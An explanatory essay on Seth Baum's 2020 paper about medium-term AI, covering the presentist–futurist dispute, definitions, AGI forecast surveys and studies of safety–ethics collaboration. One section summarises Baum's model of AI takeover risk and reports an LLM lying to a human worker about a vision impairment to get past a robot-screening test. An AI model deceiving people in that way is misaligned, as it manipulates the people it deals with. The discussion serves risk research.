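# Seth Baum's "Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society" and the Period Between Near-Term and Long-Term AI

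## What dispute was Baum's paper written to ease?

In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (2020), Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risks, discusses the "medium term" of AI, roughly the years between the systems of 2020 and the arrival of AI with human-level general intelligence. Baum mainly argues that this period matters and that researchers had largely overlooked it. He also hopes the medium term can be common ground for two groups that had argued for several years, at times bitterly, about whether present AI or far more capable future AI deserves the attention.

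Baum runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a nonprofit think tank that works on events that could badly harm or destroy human civilization. According to GCRI, he and Tony Barrett founded it in 2011 after meeting at a conference of the Society for Risk Analysis. AI is only one of his subjects, and his *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) also lists papers on nuclear winter, asteroid deflection, pandemic refuges and climate change. He wrote his doctoral dissertation, in geography, on discounting in climate assessment, which means giving harms less weight the further away they are in time or space. Much of the disagreement between the two AI camps is also about how much weight to give the far future.

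### Futurists and presentists

The camps' names come from Baum's earlier paper, *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He calls people "futurists" if they want attention to go to radically transformative long-term AI, and "presentists" if they want it to go to existing and near-term AI. He admits that this is a generalization and that some experts hold both views.

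Baum traces the futurists back to the early days of the field, when researchers such as I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky expected machines to think at a human level before long. Good warned in 1965 that machines able to improve themselves would leave human intelligence far behind. When no such machines appeared, the field went into a slump, the "AI winter", and most researchers turned to narrow systems, each suited to one kind of task. By Baum's account, the presentist camp began then, and mainstream AI developed some disdain for talk of the far future. The dispute intensified again in the mid-2010s. Deep learning, a method that trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, became good enough for uses like medical diagnosis. That drew people to near-term AI and also made the more ambitious forecasts seem less far-fetched. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*,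 a book about machines much smarter than people, and celebrities such as Elon Musk spoke publicly about the danger.

Baum finds two different motives among futurists. Some simply want to build a general intelligence, one that can think across many domains. He quotes the researcher Shane Legg, who called this "the grand dream of artificial intelligence". These futurists accept that their work may have little practical use for a long time. Many also believe, as the AI researcher Ben Goertzel does, that a general system differs in kind from a narrow one and so needs its own research.

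Other futurists come to focus on AI for ethical reasons. If every human life counts equally, then arguably future lives count too, and there could be many more of those than there are people alive today. Futurists who reason this way look for whatever might change the whole course of civilization. AI qualifies if there is any chance that it could take over the world, even centuries from now.

This ethical motive explains some of the bad temper. Such a futurist weighs long-term AI against nuclear war and global warming when deciding what deserves attention, and hardly considers near-term AI. Baum gives the uncomfortable example of racial bias in software that evaluates criminals, which can mean harsher prison sentences for African-Americans. A futurist may set this bias aside because it probably has little effect on the long-run future. Yet that choice rests on the equal worth of all people,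 the same principle that makes racial bias wrong.

Presentists, as Baum describes them, want to work on real systems and avoid speculation. Most AI researchers see this as ordinary scientific professionalism. Nobody can test claims about machines that nobody knows how to build, so such claims have little scientific credibility, and making them puts a researcher's reputation at risk. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson wrote that researchers worried they would "risk losing our respectability". They also remember earlier rounds of hype and disappointment. Some have no special interest in AI's social effects, near-term or long-term, and consider them somebody else's job. Those who are interested focus on existing systems, and politicians and the public are receptive because they also prefer problems they can already see.

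Baum based these descriptions on reading, observation and his dealings with both camps. He did not survey anyone, so it's unclear how many people fit either description.

### Crawford, Ng and Etzioni

Baum treats a complaint by Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, as typical. In *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, a June 2016 *New York Times* op-ed, Crawford called the "hand-wringing" over superintelligence a distraction from "the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". She meant sexism, racism and other discrimination in the algorithms that sort people into categories and decide which advertisements they see. She noted that the warnings about superintelligence had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences.

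This objection holds only to the extent that the two concerns compete for the same money and attention. If Baum is right about the ethical futurists, much of their effort would otherwise have gone to nuclear war or climate change, and work on biased software would have gained little.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, thought it was not yet useful to worry about an evil superintelligence. In an answer that HuffPost reprinted as *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he compared this fear to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody has landed. He wrote that almost all the value of deep learning still came from supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples that people have labeled, and that the supply of labeled data limits how far this can go. Researchers hoped for a breakthrough beyond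 supervised learning, but none could predict when it would come. He believed the fears were already leading policymakers to spend resources on "a phantom".

Ng could be milder in person. At a San Francisco conference in March 2016, he said he had no objection to committees on killer robots but did not want to sit on one, as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*. He did worry about work, predicting that AI would replace jobs "in the next couple of years". He suggested a basic income or paying people to study, which he thought the United States might accept more readily.

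But Ng's remark about breakthroughs also supports the other side of the dispute, because if nobody can predict when one will come, nobody can be confident that it is far off.

The longest exchange was about when AI might reach superintelligence. In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, had the research society AAAI send 193 of its fellows a one-question survey asking when they thought we would achieve superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. In *MIT Technology Review* that September, Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts saw AI as a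 threat to humanity.

Six weeks later the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell answered Etzioni in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell had himself ticked "more than 25 years", but he still thought AI was a threat. Bostrom, unlike Etzioni, had asked researchers about danger, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or catastrophic for humanity. By Etzioni's logic, they added, we should also ignore climate change. They also noted that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine" in September 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

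Dafoe and Russell are right that one survey question about timing can't show what people think about a risk. But their reply does little to resolve Ng's difficulty, because it can still be unclear what anyone should have done in 2016 about a real danger that was decades away.

### The 2018 remedy

Baum first tried to reconcile the two sides in October 2016, after Etzioni's article and before the reply to it. In a column for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Baum (2016) wrote that nobody has to choose between short-term and long-term AI threats, because some actions address both. The 2018 paper develops this idea and also proposes dividing the camps differently.

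The new division would separate "societalists", who hold that people should develop AI for its effects on society, from "intellectualists", who want to develop it for its own sake. Someone worried about biased software and someone worried about human extinction would both be societalists. The division would also split each of the old camps, because a futurist pursuing the grand dream and a presentist who leaves social effects to others may both be intellectualists.

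Baum openly favors the societalists. He rewrites Crawford's passage to make "intellectual triumphalism" about AI the distraction, and adds a possible existential threat to the problems it distracts from. The dispute therefore continues with a new target, which Baum thinks is easier to argue against because AI researchers have the same responsibility to help society as anyone else.

Baum names three things that societalists of both kinds could do together. The first is to change the field's social norms so that researchers see benefit to society as a normal part of their work. He would start with near-term issues, because researchers are easier to persuade about those, and he expects the benefits to extend to long-term AI. Norms can last, so researchers may still hold these when today's long-term AI becomes near-term, and would then apply them to it. Some may also start to reflect on which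 effects they ought to care about, and come to care about future generations. To support the claim that norms can last, Baum points to norms against slavery, racism and sexism. These show that some norms last, but they are weak evidence about norms in a young industry with a great deal of money at stake.

Some technical research is relevant to both near-term and long-term AI, because some safety problems look much the same in weak and strong systems. In his *Bulletin* column, Baum compares a military drone that kills civilians along with terrorists to a superintelligence that is designed to work on the stock market but physically attacks people. Both machines do harm as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, and how to prevent this was an open research problem. The 2018 paper cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on unintended harms from near-term AI by Dario Amodei and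 colleagues. Amodei said in an interview that the problems were also relevant to long-term AI and that people from both camps had praised the work.

Governments had little AI expertise, which Baum blamed partly on the high salaries that companies offered and partly on libertarian attitudes in the technology world. Work on near-term rules would give legal scholars and officials practice with the subject. It would also create demand for AI experts in government, and Baum suggested fellowships and permanent posts for them. Lawmakers could write some rules generally enough to still apply as the technology changes, and set up institutions that outlast any particular system.

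Baum acknowledges that most of this starts from near-term AI because researchers and officials are already interested in it. Presentists give up very little by agreeing, but futurists have to trust that norms, methods and institutions from the 2010s will still exist and be suitable when much more capable AI arrives.

### From shared actions to a shared period

The 2020 paper briefly addresses that weak spot. Baum repeats the case for shared actions, then notes that we may need to understand what happens in between to judge whether today's system designs and institutions will persist into the long term. The medium term therefore matters to the earlier plan even if nobody finds it interesting for its own sake.

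Baum adds a period that both camps could study, early enough for presentists and late enough for futurists. He calls this idea the medium-term AI hypothesis. It requires more agreement than the 2018 plan did, because two people can support the same policy for unrelated reasons while disagreeing about everything else, but to share a subject they must both think the same years are worth studying. Baum thought it unlikely that the two camps did in 2020, given how little attention anyone had paid to the medium term.

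Baum knew of only two earlier publications that singled out the medium term, both from 2019 and both with Edward Parson of the UCLA School of Law as first author. The later one, *Artificial Intelligence's Societal Impacts, Governance, and Ethics*, introduces the results of a summer institute in Edmonton, where 80 researchers, professionals and students met that July to work on AI and society. In it, Parson, Fyshe and Lizotte (2019) write that attention to AI's impacts clusters at two ends, which they attribute to the habits of academic disciplines. People whose training makes them comfortable with speculation, often technical AI researchers and philosophers, focus on the endpoint of superintelligence, which lends itself to elegant theory. Most others focus on current problems and historical precedents, because their fields discourage speculation and require observable evidence. That leaves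 few people to study the middle range, where AI might transform societies while remaining mostly under human control. The paper's examples include large-scale loss of livelihoods and extreme concentration of wealth and power.

They call this account "a little glib" and don't support it with a count of papers or researchers. It also agrees only partly with Baum's. Both accounts include philosophers among those drawn to the far future, but Baum describes most AI researchers as presentists who fear for their respectability. The AAAI fellows, a quarter of whom told Etzioni that superintelligence would never come, seem to fit Baum's account better.

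If Parson and colleagues are right about the cause, goodwill between the camps won't be enough to fill the gap. Researchers would also need a disciplined way to study impacts that nobody can observe yet and that theory alone can't settle. Parson and colleagues call this a profound methodological challenge but still urge the attempt, because early action in this middle range might bring large benefits. Yet observable impacts drew attention even at their own event, where the session on "larger-scale and medium-term issues" included talks on navigation systems and facial recognition, both already in use.

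## Which systems and years count as medium-term AI?

Baum's *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* lists six scales that could define where the medium term starts and stops. The most obvious is the calendar, with the near term running up to some year and the medium term up to a later one. Feasibility runs from what engineers can already build to what would be hardest to build. Certainty, which is closely related, runs from systems that people clearly can build to speculative ones. Capability (how sophisticated the AI is) and impact (how much it changes the world) both increase toward the long term, while urgency arguably decreases. The medium term is somewhere in the middle on all six.

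Presentists usually argue from the scales of feasibility and certainty, as Ng did with his remark about Mars, or from urgency. Futurists argue from capability and impact, as Good did in 1965. Few people on either side argue from dates, though Baum mentions Etzioni's 25-year horizon as an exception.

There are several ways to count impact. Baum compares the effects that near-term, medium-term and long-term AI each have on the society of their own time. He supposes that the effect is larger in each successive period, because AI will tend to have larger effects as it becomes more capable and people use it more widely and for more consequential things.

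Baum sets aside two other ways of counting. If only people alive today matter morally, or if we discount future effects as economists often do, near-term AI may have the largest impact. We could also credit each period's AI with its effects on later periods. Suppose, for illustration, that A, B and C are 1, 5 and 20. If near-term AI also has an effect of 5 on medium-term society and 20 on long-term society, its total is 26, compared with 20 for long-term AI. Baum sees merit in both alternatives and doesn't argue against either. The second seems closer to how futurists think, since they care about earlier AI mainly because its effects might last.

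### Baum's definitions

Baum defines near-term AI by feasibility and long-term AI by capability. Near-term AI already exists, or people are actively developing it and have a clear path to building and deploying it. It requires only straightforward use of existing techniques, not a major research breakthrough. Long-term AI has at least human-level general intelligence. Medium-term AI lies between the two, which implies that it requires a breakthrough that may or may not come, but that it is still less generally intelligent than a person.

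Baum considered a broader definition of long-term AI that would include any AI with large and transformative effects, such as narrow systems that put huge numbers of people out of work. He decided against it because the terms are vague and the AI of 2020 arguably already met it. He admits that "clear path" is vague too.

Baum points out two ways that using two scales makes the dates messy. One is that near-term AI can stay in use for decades. The United States built the B-52H bomber in the 1960s and plans to fly it through the 2050s. If the Air Force installed the AI of 2020 in it, that software might still be running in the 2050s, much as some American nuclear weapon systems were still using 8-inch floppy disks in 2016. Baum would still classify the software as near-term AI.

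The other complication is that human-level AI might come soon. To show how uncertain the date is, Baum plots the results of four surveys.

### The four surveys

Baum ran the oldest survey with Ben and Ted Goertzel at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for general AI at about human level or above. They asked 21 attendees about four milestones: passing the Turing test (conversing well enough to seem human), solving problems as well as a third-grader, doing Nobel-quality science, and superhuman intelligence. Baum plots the superhuman milestone. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that participants expected superhuman intelligence last or at the same time as the others, which would make its median date no earlier than the one for Nobel-quality science. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) notes that people who attend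 such a conference are probably unusually optimistic about AGI.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, reported an informal poll at another conference and advised readers to take it with "a large grain of salt". For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) wrote to a broader group of about 550 people in 2012 and 2013, including conference attendees, members of a Greek AI association and 100 of the most cited AI researchers. In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues conducted the largest of the four surveys, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). They contacted 1,634 authors from two leading machine learning conferences, and 21% replied.

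| Survey | Replies | What the AI can do | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 (2009) | 21 | Pass the Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| AGI-09 (2009) | 21 | Nobel-quality science | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom (2011) | 35 | Substitute for people in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Müller and Bostrom (2012–2013) | 170 | Most professions, at least as well as a typical person | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
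| Grace and colleagues (2016) | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2025 | 2061 | – |

The dates are medians, except that Grace and colleagues averaged the respondents' probability curves. The surveys are less comparable than they look in the table, because a machine that does most jobs as well as a typical person is much less impressive than one that does every task better. Wording matters even within one survey. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines could take over every occupation, which the researchers considered a logically similar question, and the 50% date was 122 years away instead of 45. Baum doubted that the respondents, or perhaps anyone, had real expertise in predicting such dates.

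Machine learning researchers gave similar answers in late 2019, when Baum was working on his paper. According to *Forecasting AI Progress*, they put a 50% chance on human-level AI by 2060. On that estimate, the medium term would last for most of the following 40 years.

### Forecasts in 2026

Forecast dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) have since moved much closer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organization RAND, reviews these forecasts. In early 2026, prediction markets and models that extrapolate from computing power had central estimates in the 2030s, and some leaders of top AI companies expected AGI within one to four years. Researchers were more cautious. In the latest large survey, from 2023, their median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047,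 which was 13 years earlier than the median from a survey the year before.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports newer answers from a panel surveyed in April and May. Under its demanding definition, AGI is a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs at most five times as much as the human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, who have strong records at predicting events, had a median of 2047.

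The strict definition probably explains part of the gap between these experts and the company leaders, but it can't explain all of it, because Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data. Baum's medium term ends by about 2030 if the company leaders are right, but lasts another two decades if the panel's median is right.

### An AGI with a clear path

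Baum treats early AGI as a complication about dates, but it is also a problem for his definitions. Suppose a company knows how to build an AGI with existing techniques and only has to finish the data center. This AGI is near-term because the path to building it is clear, and long-term because of its capabilities, so no medium term separates the two.

The B-52H doesn't raise this problem because its software would only ever have one label, even though it would still be running at a surprisingly late date. Baum nearly raises the problem when he writes that the earliest estimates for AGI may fall within the near term, but he doesn't say what would then remain of the medium term.

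The easiest fix is to classify systems by capability, so that any human-level AI counts as long-term, however clear the path to it is. No system then has two labels. The medium term can still shrink to nothing, but that seems like the right result if AGI needs no further breakthrough.

The fix leaves the word "clear" ambiguous. A company leader who expects AGI in two years presumably sees a clear path to it, and a panelist who expects it in 2050 presumably doesn't. They could agree on everything present AI can do and still disagree about whether any medium term remains.

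### Scale, control and separate scales

*Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context* (Parson, Re and colleagues, February 2019), the earlier of Parson's two papers that year, avoids the problem by defining the medium term through AI's role in society. Parson and colleagues observe that current AI mostly fits into decisions that people and organizations already make. It helps a doctor or replaces a driver, and existing firms sell it to existing customers. In their medium term, AI operates at a greater scale, with more scope, complexity and integration.

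They describe three forms this could take. AI might do roughly what people and organizations do now, but on such a scale that the current decision-makers lose power or their aims change. It might take deliberate control of outcomes that no single actor decides today, such as those of markets or the international system. Or it might do things that nobody does now. Their examples include AI that coordinates production on a larger scale than any present company, and AI that replaces some of the work of legislatures and courts.

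The medium term lasts as long as humans control AI, meaning that people still largely develop and deploy it and it doesn't direct itself.

Baum calls this definition reasonable, especially for studying governance, but he has two quibbles. Near-term AI is arguably already at a large scale, so there may be no clear line between it and medium-term AI. Long-term AI also won't necessarily escape human control. If people built a human-level AI and kept it firmly under control, Baum would call it long-term, while Parson and colleagues would call it medium-term.

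In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Prunkl and Whittlestone prefer not to rely on a single label. They presented the paper in February 2020, the month Baum submitted his. They had noticed the same mixing of scales in other people's work. One guide to AI policy, for example, defined near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced the technology is.

Prunkl and Whittlestone propose asking four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how far in the future its effects are, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. The first two concern time, and the other two concern researchers' reasons for choosing a subject. All four are matters of degree. They think the labels "near-term" and "long-term" make some important combinations easy to overlook, such as injustices that today's algorithms cause and that later become very hard to reverse.

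This lets us describe Baum's difficult cases without contradiction. The software in the bomber is AI of modest capability with effects in the 2050s, and an AGI that arrives next year is very advanced AI with immediate effects. The drawback is that "medium-term" can now mean either the effects of current trends in five or ten years or systems that are better than today's but well short of AGI. Baum wanted one period that both camps could study, so he would have to choose between these meanings.

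### Classifying the models of 2026

Baum defined his terms relative to 2019–2020 and expected them to shift with time. The label for the leading models of December 2026 therefore depends on which date is used as the reference point. Relative to today, they are near-term because they already exist.

Recent AI models look medium-term from the standpoint of 2020. The evaluation group METR measures AI by how long a human expert would need to do the software tasks it can complete. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on May 8, 2026, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had an 80% success rate on tasks that would take an expert 3 hours and 6 minutes. Few people in 2020 probably saw a clear path to that. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2016 thought AI would need about ten years even to write high-school essays. But someone who believes that developers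 only scaled up the techniques of 2020 could argue that these models were near-term all along and that most people failed to see the path.

They would also be long-term AI if they had human-level general intelligence, which is disputed. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander writes that AI went from "dumber than a child" to expert level in many domains within a few years. That supports calling the models human-level if expertise in many fields is enough. But the experts on the institute's panel expect AGI around 2050, so they presumably don't think it is already here. Success at software tasks is also weak evidence that a model can outperform the best pharmacists or lawyers. Even the company leaders in RAND's review, who are among the most optimistic forecasters, expect AGI in one to four years.

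On balance, these views are evidence against the long-term label. But the forecasts are from the first half of 2026, models have improved since, and the panel may be too cautious. Its median expert predicted that the best model would reach 3.4 hours on METR's measure by the end of the year, and Mythos came close while the survey was still open.

Under the definition from February 2019, whether a model counts as medium-term AI depends on how people use it. A company that has a model write code in place of a programmer is using near-term AI, because the company and the job both existed before. If a government let the same model decide cases across a whole country, that could be medium-term AI. These models haven't passed the upper limit, because people still develop and deploy them. Parson and colleagues warned, though, that the practical extent of human control might be ambiguous. That extent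 becomes harder to judge as models work longer without anyone checking them.

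## Why would both camps care about the medium term, and do they?

The medium-term AI hypothesis, that some intermediate period of AI is important from both camps' perspectives, could easily be false. In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, Baum notes that this period might instead be a "dead zone", too uncertain for presentists and too insignificant for futurists.

### Would agree, or should agree

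The hypothesis has an empirical form and a normative form. The empirical form is that presentists and futurists already consider the medium term important, or would tend to if they had the chance to think about it. The normative form is that both camps should consider it important given their values, whether or not they do.

Baum considers the empirical form more important, because he wants to bring specific people together. But testing it would require asking those people, which he leaves to later research. He argues mainly for the normative form, using public statements by members of each camp to work out what their views imply.

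Even a good normative argument might not bring the two camps together, because people don't always work on what their values imply they should. Some presentists avoid speculation partly to protect their reputations. They might accept that their existing concerns give them reason to work on a medium-term problem, but still avoid it because the argument doesn't reduce the risk to their reputations.

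### Two routes to common ground

Presentists could care about the medium term for two reasons. First, a "clear path" to building a system is a matter of degree, so their interest would probably fade gradually as the path gets less clear. Second, problems they already work on may continue into that period.

Baum's example is autonomous weapons, which use AI to select and fire on targets. Much of the debate is about whether these weapons can tell enemy soldiers from civilians. Baum writes that near-term AI can't do this adequately but that medium-term AI might. Anyone who worries about today's weapons therefore has a reason to think about medium-term AI.

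The medium term matters to futurists because people will design and build the first AGI during it. They would care most about the years just before AGI, and about earlier years only to the extent that those years influence AGI.

The two camps could therefore find common ground in the technology, if AI that resembles today's also shapes AGI. They could also find it in society, if today's issues persist and the society facing them shapes AGI. Autonomous weapons might provide this social common ground, because the risk to civilians would continue and military competition could feed an arms race for AGI.

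The presentist half of this example is convincing. The futurist half is more speculative, because better targeting software doesn't obviously bring anyone closer to AGI. Baum notes that people who discuss an "arms race" for long-term AI sometimes just mean competition to build it first, with no connection to weapons. He also doesn't claim that the example generalizes to other presentist concerns, such as social justice and transportation, which he says need checking case by case.

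### Continuity and the dead zone

Both routes depend on what Baum calls continuity, meaning how much AI systems and the related societal issues stay the same between now and AGI. If today's techniques and issues largely persist until then, the hypothesis is likely to hold.

Baum thinks a long medium term would probably bring less continuity and a larger dead zone, though continuity would still be possible. For example, AGI could need only one more breakthrough, which takes decades to arrive, while the issues stay much the same. If AGI were 500 years away, presentists would be unlikely to take an interest.

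Baum sketches two possibilities in a figure. In both, presentist interest falls over time while futurist interest rises, roughly exponentially. The curves overlap in one sketch and leave a gap in the other. He says the shapes have no particular basis and the sketches are purely illustrative.

Whether both camps care about the same years can depend on how long AGI takes to arrive, as in this example with invented numbers that are not Baum's. Suppose AGI arrives T years from now. Let presentist interest in the AI of year t be exp(−t/10), which starts at 1 and falls by about 63% every ten years. Let futurist interest be exp(−(T − t)/10), which rises to 1 when AGI arrives. Suppose also that a camp cares about a year if its interest is at least 0.3. Because exp(−1.2) is about 0.3, presentists care about the next 12 years and futurists about the last 12 years before AGI.

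If T is 20, futurists start to care in about year 8 and presentists stop in about year 12, so both care about the four years in between. If T is 40, presentists still stop in year 12 but futurists don't start until about year 28, so neither camp cares about the 16 years in between. The overlap disappears once T is more than about 24. The forecasts available in 2020 fell on both sides of that threshold. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040, while Grace and colleagues' respondents gave the same chance by 2061.

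The result is sensitive to the threshold, which nobody has measured. If an interest of 0.1 is enough to count as caring, each camp cares about a 23-year span, and the two spans overlap from year 17 to year 23 even when T is 40.

A dead zone also closes as time passes. In the 40-year case, AGI would be only 24 years away once 16 years had passed, and the two periods of interest would meet. So a dead zone is mainly a problem for things that people have to prepare long in advance, such as a new international institution.

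A very short wait for AGI creates a different problem. If T is 5, both camps care about all five years, but every system built before AGI may already have a clear path to being built. The camps would then agree on which years matter, but none of those years would be medium term.

### Continuity since 2020

Baum's section on medium-term techniques is a one-paragraph placeholder. He explains that computer science is not his field and leaves the subject to experts. This is a serious gap because one of his two routes depends on whether techniques persist.

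On this point, the evidence since 2020 supports the hypothesis more strongly than Baum could have shown at the time. The day before his paper came out, OpenAI posted its paper on GPT-3, an early large language model (LLM). LLMs produce text after training on huge amounts of it. GPT-3 was a transformer, a neural network designed to process sequences, and it learned by predicting the next word. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes the models behind ChatGPT and Claude in the same terms. Developers have since added other kinds of training, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, but they still use the core technique of 2020.

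It's less clear that this continuity extends to AGI. *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024) attributes recent gains largely to more data, more computing power and larger models, and reports that experts disagree about whether deep learning can handle every type of intelligence. If scaling up is enough, the technological continuity would hold, but AGI would need no breakthrough and there might be no medium term before it.

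The journal *Risk Analysis* published this paper in April 2025. In it, Baum calls LLMs arguably the first actual AI systems to raise significant concern about takeover, in which AI seizes control of the world. He identifies seven characteristics that might matter for a takeover catastrophe. Six are capabilities: increasing one's own intelligence, strategizing, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and producing economic value. The seventh is having dangerous goals. He combines them in a deliberately simple model:

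R = P_T(C1, …, C6) × P_K(C7)

Here R is the risk of catastrophe, P_T is the probability that the AI can take over, which depends on the six capabilities, and P_K is the probability of a catastrophic takeover if it can. Baum doesn't put numbers into the model because the theory and the evidence are both too uncertain.

Instead, he compared the list with what LLMs had done. One had reportedly lied to a human worker about having a vision impairment to get help with a test that screens out robots. But GPT-4 struggled to write sentences that still made sense with their words in reverse order, which the researchers who tested it attributed to weak planning. In hacking and research, LLMs mostly served as tools for people. Baum concluded that the probability of these models being able to take over was low, perhaps very low. He was less sure about future models, but thought the risk was probably low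 because deep learning seemed to have fundamental limits.

This assessment of capabilities is now out of date. The models of 2026 can complete software tasks that take an expert hours, which is hard to do without planning. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that models were "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Altman has an interest in people believing this, but models are clearly becoming more capable. Baum recommended monitoring the capabilities on his list for increases, as warning signs that might justify stronger measures, such as halting development until the danger is resolved. Better planning is one of those signs, though it is little evidence of whether a model has dangerous goals.

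The reaction to LLMs matters more for the medium-term hypothesis than the size of the risk. Presentists could study LLMs' biased text, the misinformation they might produce and the low-paid workers who help to filter out harmful content. Futurists could study the same systems as a possible path to takeover. Yet sharing a technology evidently did not give the two camps the same priorities. Baum cites a 2023 statement by Timnit Gebru and colleagues for the worry that takeover risk distracts from more immediate issues. Crawford made the same complaint in 2016.

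### Have the camps met?

Two large studies of research papers suggest that the camps still mostly work separately. Both compare AI safety, which includes work on robustness, control and catastrophic risk, with AI ethics, which focuses more on fairness, accountability and present harms.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often AI safety and ethics researchers write papers together. They collected papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1% of co-author links were within the same field, either safety or ethics. If authors in groups of these sizes chose their co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50%.

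The 83.1% probably exaggerates the separation. Roytburg and Miller interpret it as collaboration between people who focus exclusively on one field, but they also classify 51% of the authors in this network as "mixed" because their papers match keywords from both. The figures for safety authors (73.5%) and ethics authors (68.2%) are exactly what we would expect if the calculation had only two groups, so it seems either to omit the mixed authors' links or to assign each mixed author to one side. Another of their measures shows a smaller gap. It finds that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected within five co-authorship links, compared with 21.5% if the labels were random.

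Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined the content of 3,555 papers up to July 2025. About half came from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from AI safety publications, labs and individual researchers. They had a language model give each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how directly it engages with the other field and one for how far it integrates the two fields' concerns. They treated scores below 3 as low.

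| Category | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 95.4% of the total |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 |

Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, but only 1.48% of ethics papers were.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's scores don't measure motive, although the researchers describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage. A technical paper on making image recognition more reliable would count as disengaged if it never discussed ethics, and most papers in any field ignore most other fields. The researchers checked only 100 of the disengaged papers by hand, so some bridging the model missed may have gone unnoticed. Their scores agreed only modestly with the model's at first. Agreement improved after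 they read the model's explanations and changed some of their own scores, so the final agreement figure isn't an independent check.

Neither study tests Baum's hypothesis. Much safety research is about existing systems, which makes it presentist in Baum's sense. Nobody asked the authors what they thought of the medium term, and people who never write papers together might still agree that it matters.

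A few well-known writers provide more direct evidence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's project *AI Snake Oil* covered the present and near-term effects of AI. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes their shift from that focus to a framework in which AI changes society gradually, as earlier technologies did. Their essay on this framework appeared in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*, in which another group predicted that AI would radically transform the world within a decade. That November, the two groups jointly published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

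In their joint essay, both groups treat alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend, as unsolved. They agree that AI should not control critical systems on its own, and that developers should be open about their work and face independent audits. But the guide includes a section on why a middle ground is hard to find. On the other side, AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against giving "speculative" risks a low priority and against delaying preparation for risks that aren't immediate enough. These are the old arguments about certainty and urgency. Still, both groups think the coming years deserve close study, which is roughly what the empirical form of the hypothesis predicts. This is limited evidence about everyone else, since it comes from a few writers who chose to debate each other.

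### Cooperating without a shared period

Researchers can also cooperate without agreeing on which years matter. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave open whether the two fields' communities or worldviews can be united, but they want the fields to work on shared problems. For example, researchers in both fields doubt that tests of AI models measure what they are supposed to measure. Safeguards can also conflict, as when methods for reducing toxic speech make a model biased against marginalized groups. Finding a good compromise requires studying both kinds of harm.

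This has an advantage over Baum's proposal, because a researcher can see that a test is flawed without having a view on when AGI will arrive. But the 59 existing bridging papers are mostly about values and governance, and none deals with robustness against attacks, a subject that about a fifth of the disengaged papers address. It may be hard to get people to work together on shared technical problems, even if the problems are easy to list.

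Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, ask for even less agreement. They borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, where people agree on a practical measure without agreeing on the reasons for it. One of their examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They recommend such agreements when a disagreement is hard to resolve and action is urgent.

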